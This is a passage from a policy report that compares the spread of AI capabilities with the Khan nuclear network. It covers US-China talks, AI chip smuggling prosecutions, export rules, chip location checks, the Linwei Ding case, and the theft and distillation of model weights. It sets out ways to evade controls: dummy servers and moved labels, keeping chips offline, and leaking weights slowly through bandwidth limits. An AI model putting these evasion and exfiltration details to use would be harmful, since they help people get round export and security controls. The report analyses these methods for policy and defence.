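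Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions such an agreement. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened controls on technology for China, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate.

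None of these commitments restricts what either country supplies to third states. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### The American and Soviet precedent

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as an agreement between rivals. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union met in London with Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany, and all seven adopted the group's 1978 guidelines. The two superpowers had already written much of the NPT together. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellite images confirmed this, and pressure from several governments stopped the preparations.

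This cooperation took place while CoCom, the Western embargo, was keeping advanced electronics from the Soviet Union. An American embargo on China therefore does not by itself rule out cooperation over third states. But CoCom and the cooperation covered different goods. The Soviet Union had its own bombs and enrichment plants, and the Americans asked it to withhold only what both sides already had. China would have to withhold weights from others while the United States withheld from China the chips used to produce them. Chinese companies would also give up foreign users, to the benefit of their American competitors.

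The superpowers also agreed about the danger. The Soviet Union had helped China towards a bomb in the 1950s and regretted it when the two countries became enemies. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises, the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of weapons. An American plan of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues expect a similar reaction to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

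American and Chinese officials do not yet share such a view of open-weight models. A serious attack with a downloaded model might change that, particularly if it hit both countries. Until then, the item on the dialogue's agenda closest to a supplier agreement is testing before release, because a government that learns what a model can do could ask its developer not to publish the weights. Even this may be difficult. Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, also in Hatz's review, found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical work and great trust, since each side risks exposing its secrets.

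The older common interest, in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, has lasted better. After their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and on nonproliferation, as the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in *البيت الأبيض* (2026). China came to that consensus late, joining the NPT in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, 29 years after the group first met in London. Several generations of open-weight models may appear in the time a similar change of policy would take.

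## Diverted AI chips: intermediaries, transshipment and detection

Without an agreement with China, the United States relies on its own export rules to keep the best AI chips from China and other rivals. Smugglers have evaded these rules with false paperwork and shipments through third countries, much as Khan's brokers did.

### American chip rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced AI chips and servers that contain them. It also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on where the chip is going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Most of the entries below come from Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a guide for lawyers and companies to the latest rule.

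| Destination or buyer | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| China and Macau, for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |
| China and Macau, for stronger chips | Licence needed; BIS normally refuses |
| Other states under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea | Licence needed; BIS normally refuses |
| Companies anywhere with a parent in China, Macau or an embargoed state | Licence needed; BIS normally refuses |
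| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence needed since 19 November 2026, except for companies with an American headquarters or parent |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence needed for most sales, and BIS normally grants it; companies on an approved list need none |
| The rest of the roughly 45 countries on the licensing list | Licence needed, whoever the buyer is |
| Data centres anywhere that rent a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or an embargoed state | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |
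| All other countries | No licence needed, unless the buyer or the data centre falls under a rule above |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed the export category for model weights.

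BIS loosened its policy towards China itself in one respect in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case. It had previously refused nearly all licences for advanced chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must check who uses them remotely. The company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. This limit is generous, since a chip that sold 200,000 units in the United States could sell 100,000 in China. The change does not cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a company that could get H200s in Beijing would normally be unable to get them in Kuala Lumpur.

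The change has had less effect than the limit allows. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China under licence, although it earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October. In early December Congress was close to passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as strong as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had attached it to the annual defence bill, along with a measure on tracking chips and another on chipmaking equipment.

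### Three American prosecutions

The largest case concerns servers from an American manufacturer that prosecutors do not name. Reuters reports that most people take it to be Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. The Justice Department's March 2026 release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, identifies the accused as Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

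According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. People working for the scheme allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker had filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If this was the same inspection, and each server should have held the usual eight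 chips, about 17,000 chips were missing.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, and Chang is a fugitive.

A smaller case, Operation Gatekeeper, involved Hao Global, a company that Alan Hao Hsu founded in Texas in 2014 and left inactive until October 2024. He then started buying Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, using a vacant office suite and a fake address, according to Covering Katy's local news report *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. By May 2025 he had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips, probably about 5,000, and had paid $53 million.

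The buyers in China provided almost all of that money. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) puts the transfers from China at $50 million and reports that the authorities seized $50 million in chips and cash. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, were arrested later. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, according to Mondaq's *DOJ announces shutdown of major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The ring used shell companies, falsified papers and fake labels.

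In the third case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others sent servers worth more than $300 million to Malaysia and Singapore, when exports there needed no licence, and named permitted users in those countries. The servers allegedly went on to buyers in China, including the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Lui appeared in court on 1 October 2026.

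More is known about how the goods moved than about what first alerted investigators. Agents caught up with Hsu within about a year of his first purchases, while the scheme involving Sun began around October 2023 and led to charges 29 months later. Lui was arrested about two years after his last alleged shipments. American agencies have acted much faster in these cases than they did against Khan's exports, but chips lose their value faster than centrifuges, and two years is long enough to train several models on diverted chips.

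### How many chips reached China

The prosecutions give a rough minimum for the number of chips diverted. Together the three cases involve just under $3 billion in chips and servers, although some of the $2.5 billion in the largest case may not have gone to China. If each chip accounted for $30,000 to $60,000 of the price, the total is 50,000 to 100,000 chips over about two and a half years. That price range is a loose assumption based on market rates.

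The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of the whole trade in June 2025. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers relied on press reports and other indirect evidence, and had to judge how much of the trade never became public. A month later the *Financial Times* reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the same assumed prices, that pace would amount to about 65,000 to 135,000 chips a year. Smugglers charge a premium, so the true number would be lower.

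Trade statistics are limited evidence of smuggling because they do not separate chips that stay in the importing country from chips that smugglers send on. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in the 2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but many of those chips run in local data centres, where Chinese customers rent some of them.

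The estimates also leave out some transactions that may have been legal. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the first step would normally need no licence.

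DeepSeek says it used 2,048 chips to train V3, the model on which its R1 is based, so even the low estimate of 10,000 chips would be enough for about five such projects at once. The difference between 10,000 and 140,000 chips hardly matters to a government trying to keep China from training any strong model, but it matters a great deal to one trying to limit how many people and companies in China can use such models.

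### The same trade with different goods

| | Khan's order for Libya | Diverted AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | About a million parts for 10,000 centrifuges | Finished chips and servers |
| Makers | About half a dozen main workshops and many smaller firms | A few chip designers, mainly one Taiwanese manufacturer, and some server companies |
| Named buyers | Trading companies in Dubai | A company in Southeast Asia; false end users in Malaysia and Singapore |
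| Intermediate places | Dubai's free zone | Malaysia, Singapore and, in other cases, Thailand and Hong Kong |
| Disguise | Papers for "used machine parts"; a story about the oil industry | Unmarked boxes, fake labels, dummy servers |
| People inside the supply chain | Urs Tinner at the Malaysian factory | Allegedly a co-founder and a sales manager of the server company |
| Work after delivery | Years of learning to run the machines | Ordinary data-centre work |

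The intermediate stage has changed least since Khan's time. Singapore and Hong Kong are free ports with enormous legitimate trade, and before November 2026 an American exporter could send chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence unless a restricted company was behind the purchase. A false end user in either country was therefore as useful to a smuggler as a Dubai trading company had been to Tahir.

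Chips should be much easier to trace than centrifuge parts. Even specialists struggled to recognise the parts from the Malaysian workshop, but anyone in the business can recognise an Nvidia server, and the manufacturer knows each one's serial number. Because so few companies make advanced chips, a government can get records of nearly every first sale from them. It loses track of the hardware at the second or third sale, when a distributor or data centre passes it to somebody else. The stickers in Sun's warehouse show why a list of serial numbers is not enough if inspectors only read the labels.

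Chip smugglers have two advantages that Khan's brokers lacked. They need no scarce experts, so arresting one broker does not leave the customer without help, whereas Libya would have had no help without Khan's network. Their customers can also use half of a server order as soon as it arrives, whereas Libya could do nothing with its L-2 parts because the rotors never came.

Governments in the intermediate states are under more pressure than Malaysia or the Emirates were before 2004. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or bans on particular companies. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new licences will probably push some of the trade to other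 countries, so the rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the five.

### Making a chip prove where it is

A chip can prove its identity by signing messages with a secret key stored inside it, whereas a sticker with a serial number can be moved to another machine. If a trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the signed reply, the delay also limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most about 100 km of distance.

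Suppose a company says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a trusted computer there sends them a message. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than about 1,000 km away, and therefore not in China. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so cheating can only make a chip look farther away.

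There are two obvious ways to evade this check. A skilled attacker might extract the chip's key and put it in a device in Kuala Lumpur, though this would take much more work than moving a sticker. It is simpler to keep the chip off the internet. Some honest customers also do this for security reasons, so a chip's failure to respond justifies an inspection but does not prove diversion.

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would require some method of checking where exported chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, as far as practicable. The department would choose the mechanism, and either timed replies or periodic audits at the buyer's site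 would qualify.

Rehman objects that audits at predictable intervals let the owner prepare, and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at short notice. The objection is sound, but the dummy servers suggest that even a surprise visit might not detect missing chips. Inspectors also have to switch on a sample of the machines and have the chips sign a message.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his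 account. The company's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for American government audits.

Security is a better objection than feasibility. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. A chip that only responds to a timed query gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can be turned off remotely, but foreign customers may not trust that the chip does only that. A few days before Reber wrote, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and the company denied that the chip had them. If buyers in other countries became similarly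 suspicious, they might prefer Chinese chips once these were good enough.

Fleet Intelligence also works only if customers run it. A front company that plans to resell its servers has no reason to install the software, and might avoid the requirement by not calling itself a cloud company. The bill would not help with chips that have already reached China.

### Customer checks and enforcement

Under the November rule, an exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether people or companies in China or another restricted state own or control any of them, before supplying it. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the duty as a significant new burden, and the firm's clients will have to employ more people to meet it.

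This is better than relying on an end-use certificate, but it still depends on sellers wanting to find out about their customers. A ten-year-old company with no trading record and a vacant office was trying to buy $160 million of chips, and a visit to its address would have raised doubts. No customer check works if people inside the selling company are helping the buyer, as prosecutors allege in the case of Liaw and Chang.

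More enforcement staff would help with the first of these problems and perhaps the second. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2023 that one American export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia. One person could not regularly visit the warehouses and data centres of four of the largest importers, let alone test their machines. Even fifty more officers would cost little compared with the value of the trade.

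But officers can follow up a warning only if their superiors want them to. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, became the subject of a political dispute in November 2026. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, says that the Commerce Department received a classified warning about the company in May and failed to act on it, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that his department and several others had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of companies suspected of smuggling. If Cantwell is right, the delay resembles the years before the seizure of the *BBC China*. Her claim comes from one side of a partisan argument, and the warning remains secret.

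### Renting computing power

Renting chips in a foreign data centre does not move them, so for years it did not count as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations. As a result, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them lawfully in Southeast Asia.

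The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or an embargoed state access to more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centres that work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on Chinese ones. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which helps online shops and social media companies.

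A Chinese company could stay under the threshold and still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with roughly the same rated performance as the H100. On 750 chips, that run would take about five months. The figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, and the strongest models of 2026 need far more computing. The company could also rent from several unconnected providers, as Ansari warned. That would work well for running finished models, because each server can answer users independently, but it would not help much with one large training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly.

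Lawyers disagree about whether BIS has the authority to do this. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to extend the agency's powers, and BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it assumed it needed the change. BIS now maintains that part of the restriction has existed since 2023, when it began to require licences for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. It reads this phrase as covering a data centre abroad where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. National Law Review's article mocks the claim that renting had been illegal all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals contestable. As recently as May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance telling genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop using their chips. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access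 would strengthen the government's position.

Even if the rule survives a challenge, it may not be the best use of BIS's powers. A data centre that rents out chips keeps control of them. It can record how much computing power its customers use and cut them off the same day, whereas nobody can recall a server that has reached Shenzhen. Chinese companies that could rent chips had less reason to smuggle them, and closing the legal route will raise the price that smugglers can charge. But a Chinese company can train models on rented chips and keep the models after it is cut off.

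Licensing could combine some of the advantages of both policies if BIS approved rentals on condition that operators reported their customers' activity. BIS has left room for this by promising to decide case by case, but has not explained what it will consider. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS has not said what will happen to those whose applications are still pending then.

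## Stolen weights, departing staff and copied methods

Export licences work on chips because somebody has to ship them. Khan left the Netherlands with copied blueprints and the names of the companies that made the parts, which no customs officer was looking for. An AI equivalent of Khan would be one person who left a developer and took enough to give another state an ability it lacked. That person would also need a laboratory, trained staff and years of government funding, all of which Pakistan gave Khan. In the best-documented AI case so far, the engineer had the files but very little of that support.

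### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in California in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the systems that make thousands of AI chips run as one supercomputer, so he could read internal documents about Google's and Nvidia's chips. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading such documents to a personal account. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, and Google's leak-detection software missed them.

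The Wire China, which covered the trial, puts the total at more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors claimed that 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes these secrets as details of Google's chips and network cards and of the software that coordinates them. Ding had taken part of the design of a system that trains AI, but the list includes no model weights.

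Ding had trouble finding an employer or investors in China. A recruiter introduced him to six companies with little success. One rejected him for having too little experience in chip development, and another thought Google's systems were so self-contained that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere. A start-up, Rongshu, made him its chief technology officer, but he and its chairman approached three investment firms and all declined. One said the pitch lacked detail on how to build the product. Ding then founded his own company, Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees. In November 2023 he told an audience of investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a supercomputer.

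Khan could have made a similar claim in 1975, but his government believed him and gave him a laboratory. It is unknown whether Ding could have built anything. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. His case is good evidence that an insider can easily copy documents, but it provides almost no evidence of what a rival state could do with them.

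In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions that August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reason, that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a state talent-recruitment programme months after the last of those uploads. Similarly, the British file on Khan gives no grounds for believing that he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1974. A person can copy secrets for his own career and find a government to use them later.

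On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for the offence. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

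### Chip engineers who changed employers

The chip industry has produced closer parallels. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at TSMC, left the company in 2009 and later worked for its rival Samsung. TSMC sued, and a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. About two years later SMIC began mass production of a much more advanced generation of chips. Liang is probably the closest equivalent to Khan in this field, although he had Chinese engineers and a large company to work with. He could help SMIC use its equipment better, but it still could not buy ASML's most advanced machines.

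In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the transfer of memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. They alleged that one researcher had copied hundreds of production steps by hand, which no monitoring software would detect. In a smaller case in July 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chip information to Russia in breach of sanctions.

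Proving that a foreign state was behind a theft is harder. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing secrets from the American company Micron, but in 2024 an American judge acquitted UMC's Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua, of economic espionage. In both this case and Ding's, another prominent one that ended in partial acquittal, the evidence of theft was stronger than the evidence about who was meant to gain.

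### How much of a method fits in a conversation

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether an internal Google library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that what a person knew was no longer confidential after they left the job. He was partly right. American law protects a specific secret even if an employee has memorised it, but not the general skill an employee gains at work, and California courts will not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

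Departing staff can take algorithmic insights with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines these as techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some are huge, such as a complete training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. Others, such as a new way of phrasing instructions to a model, fit into a few sentences of conversation. Experts consulted for the report said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call before Google published it in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, so a company cannot count on its most important secrets being the hardest to steal.

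A stolen insight is most valuable to someone who already has chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which made chatbots much more useful. Learning of this technique before publication would not have given a rival a model to run, but the rival could have used it to improve every model it trained afterwards.

People can also develop many methods without stealing them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half of them had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at full size takes far more chips. So a researcher who changes employers may be most useful for knowing which ideas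 failed. A list of failures is easy to remember and could save a rival months of expensive experiments. In 1964, Union Carbide's forecasters similarly estimated that knowing of American centrifuge work would save an industrial country three years.

The best argument against an AI equivalent of Khan is that so many people have such knowledge. Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI. They publish, change jobs and talk to each other, and Chinese companies hire some of them openly. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December. Each probably brought useful experience to a company that already had strong staff. A smaller state without such companies would gain much less from hiring one such researcher, as Libya gained little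 from its foreign expert.

### Security levels for weights and methods

Weights are easier to guard than methods, because a developer can keep them on a few servers and most staff never need to copy them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It also defines five security levels, each of which adds measures to the one below it to stop a more capable attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scale to methods.

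| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example for weights | Example for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Login with more than a password | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops | Only the teams that need sensitive research see it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Staff can use the weights only through software that resists copying | No personal devices or removable storage; screening of new staff |
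| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Strict rules on foreign travel; soundproof rooms |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's best tools | Storage on a completely isolated network | Security clearances or equivalent vetting; no remote work; living quarters on site |

An insider with little money belongs at level 3 because he starts with access that an outsider would have to gain. RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. RAND also judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security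 agencies.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data, such as the one at level 4, are useful. The answer depends on how many customers share the connection. At one megabit per second, copying out the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek's R1 would take about two months. But the model's answers leave through the same connection, and if each user receives 30 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, one megabit per second serves only about a thousand users at once. A million users need nearly a gigabit per second, and a thief who diverted 1 per cent of that unnoticed would have the whole file within a week.

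Outsiders know little about which level of security the leading companies have reached. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report that compared their security to Swiss cheese, but that report is more than a year old and came from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that argues for tighter controls. Model weights have also leaked without espionage. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared them with researchers. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models.

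### Stolen weights and centrifuge drawings

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), according to RAND. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated in 2024 that running such a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or under seven dollars per million words. Libya, by contrast, reportedly paid the Khan network about $100 million and could not get a centrifuge cascade to work.

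A stolen model has the same limits as a downloaded one. It takes thousands of chips to serve a whole country, and it soon goes out of date. The P-1 centrifuge stayed useful for much longer. It was an old design when Khan sold it, but Iran filled its plant at Natanz with P-1s in 2007, twenty years after the first sale. A stolen model may be a few months ahead of what anyone can download, and then the thief has to steal its successor or learn to train one. Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but not the failed experiments, the data or how to keep a large training run going. A state that wanted to keep up by theft alone would need a permanent source inside the company.

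This limit may weaken, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of it within several years. A thief who copied a model good enough to do such research would also gain some of the skill needed to improve it. Khan had to write to former colleagues for missing information, and his customers kept returning to the network with questions. A state with such a model could ask the model instead, as long as it had enough chips to test the answers.

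### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing a file. In distillation, it sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model's abilities.

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using the outputs of its Claude models on a large scale to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer might also send. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress in the same month.

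The accusations rest on the companies' own records, which outsiders cannot examine, and the effect on the Chinese models is uncertain. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At 2,000 tokens each, that would be 300 million tokens, or about 0.002 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. The last stages of training use much less data, so the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax could have mattered more. The developers' moral case is weaker than it would be for stolen weights because, although distillation breaks their terms of service, they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

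Distillation copies only part of a model's ability, and the copier still needs chips and engineers to train a model. A third state without an AI industry would gain much more from a free Chinese model. Distillation mainly helps companies already close behind the leaders, just as nuclear assistance most helped states that could almost do the work themselves.

### What a developer would notice, and whom it must tell

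Distillation is the easiest of these methods to detect, because every question passes through the developer's servers. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. Google took much longer to discover what Ding had done. The dates below come from The Wire China, the Department of Justice and DIGITIMES's *Chinese ex-Google employee stole company's AI secrets*.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
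|---|---|---|
| May 2022 – May 2023 | Uploaded the files | Nothing |
| Early December 2023 | Was in China, while a colleague scanned his badge at the office in California | Had noticed 66 uploaded files |
| 8 December | Denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files | Closed the inquiry |
| Mid-December | Downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer and booked a one-way flight to Beijing | Nothing more |
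| 26 December | Resigned | |
| 29 December | | Learned from a tip about his presentation in Beijing, then found the other uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | Was at home when the FBI searched the house, a day before his flight | Had given the FBI its findings |

Google took 19 months from the first upload to discover the theft, and did so because someone outside its security systems spoke up. That was still far quicker than the governments that pursued Khan, but Google had an employee under contract, his laptop and complete logs, and had already stopped looking once. FDO made similarly poor use of Frits Veerman's detailed warning about Khan.

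A foreign intelligence service would be harder to catch. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learns of the great majority of attacks by well-resourced states. Stealing a file also leaves the original in place, and the thief can run the model on a private network, where no outsider would see its answers. Inspectors traced Iran's centrifuges to Pakistan through uranium dust, but only after they had entered the plant. An investigator who got access to a suspect model could compare its answers with the original's, though further training would make the answers less similar. A copied method may leave no evidence at all, because a rival can always say that its own researchers had the same idea.

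A developer that does notice a theft has only limited legal duties to report it. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if death or injury results. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for advanced models promise to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cyberattack that matters to investors. None of these rules clearly obliges a developer to tell its competitors, who may have the same intruder in their systems, or the governments whose networks a thief might attack with the model.

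Nobody can recall stolen weights. Libya shipped its centrifuges to the United States, but the IAEA could not rule out that copies of the electronic files existed. Early detection is useful because it gives others warning. If a stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, each week's notice gives companies another week to repair them, and governments could watch for large purchases of chips by the likely thief. A developer has reasons to keep quiet, including its reputation, its share price and the risk of lawsuits, so a duty to report any theft of advanced weights promptly and in confidence would be more useful than the present rules.

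### What tighter secrecy would cost

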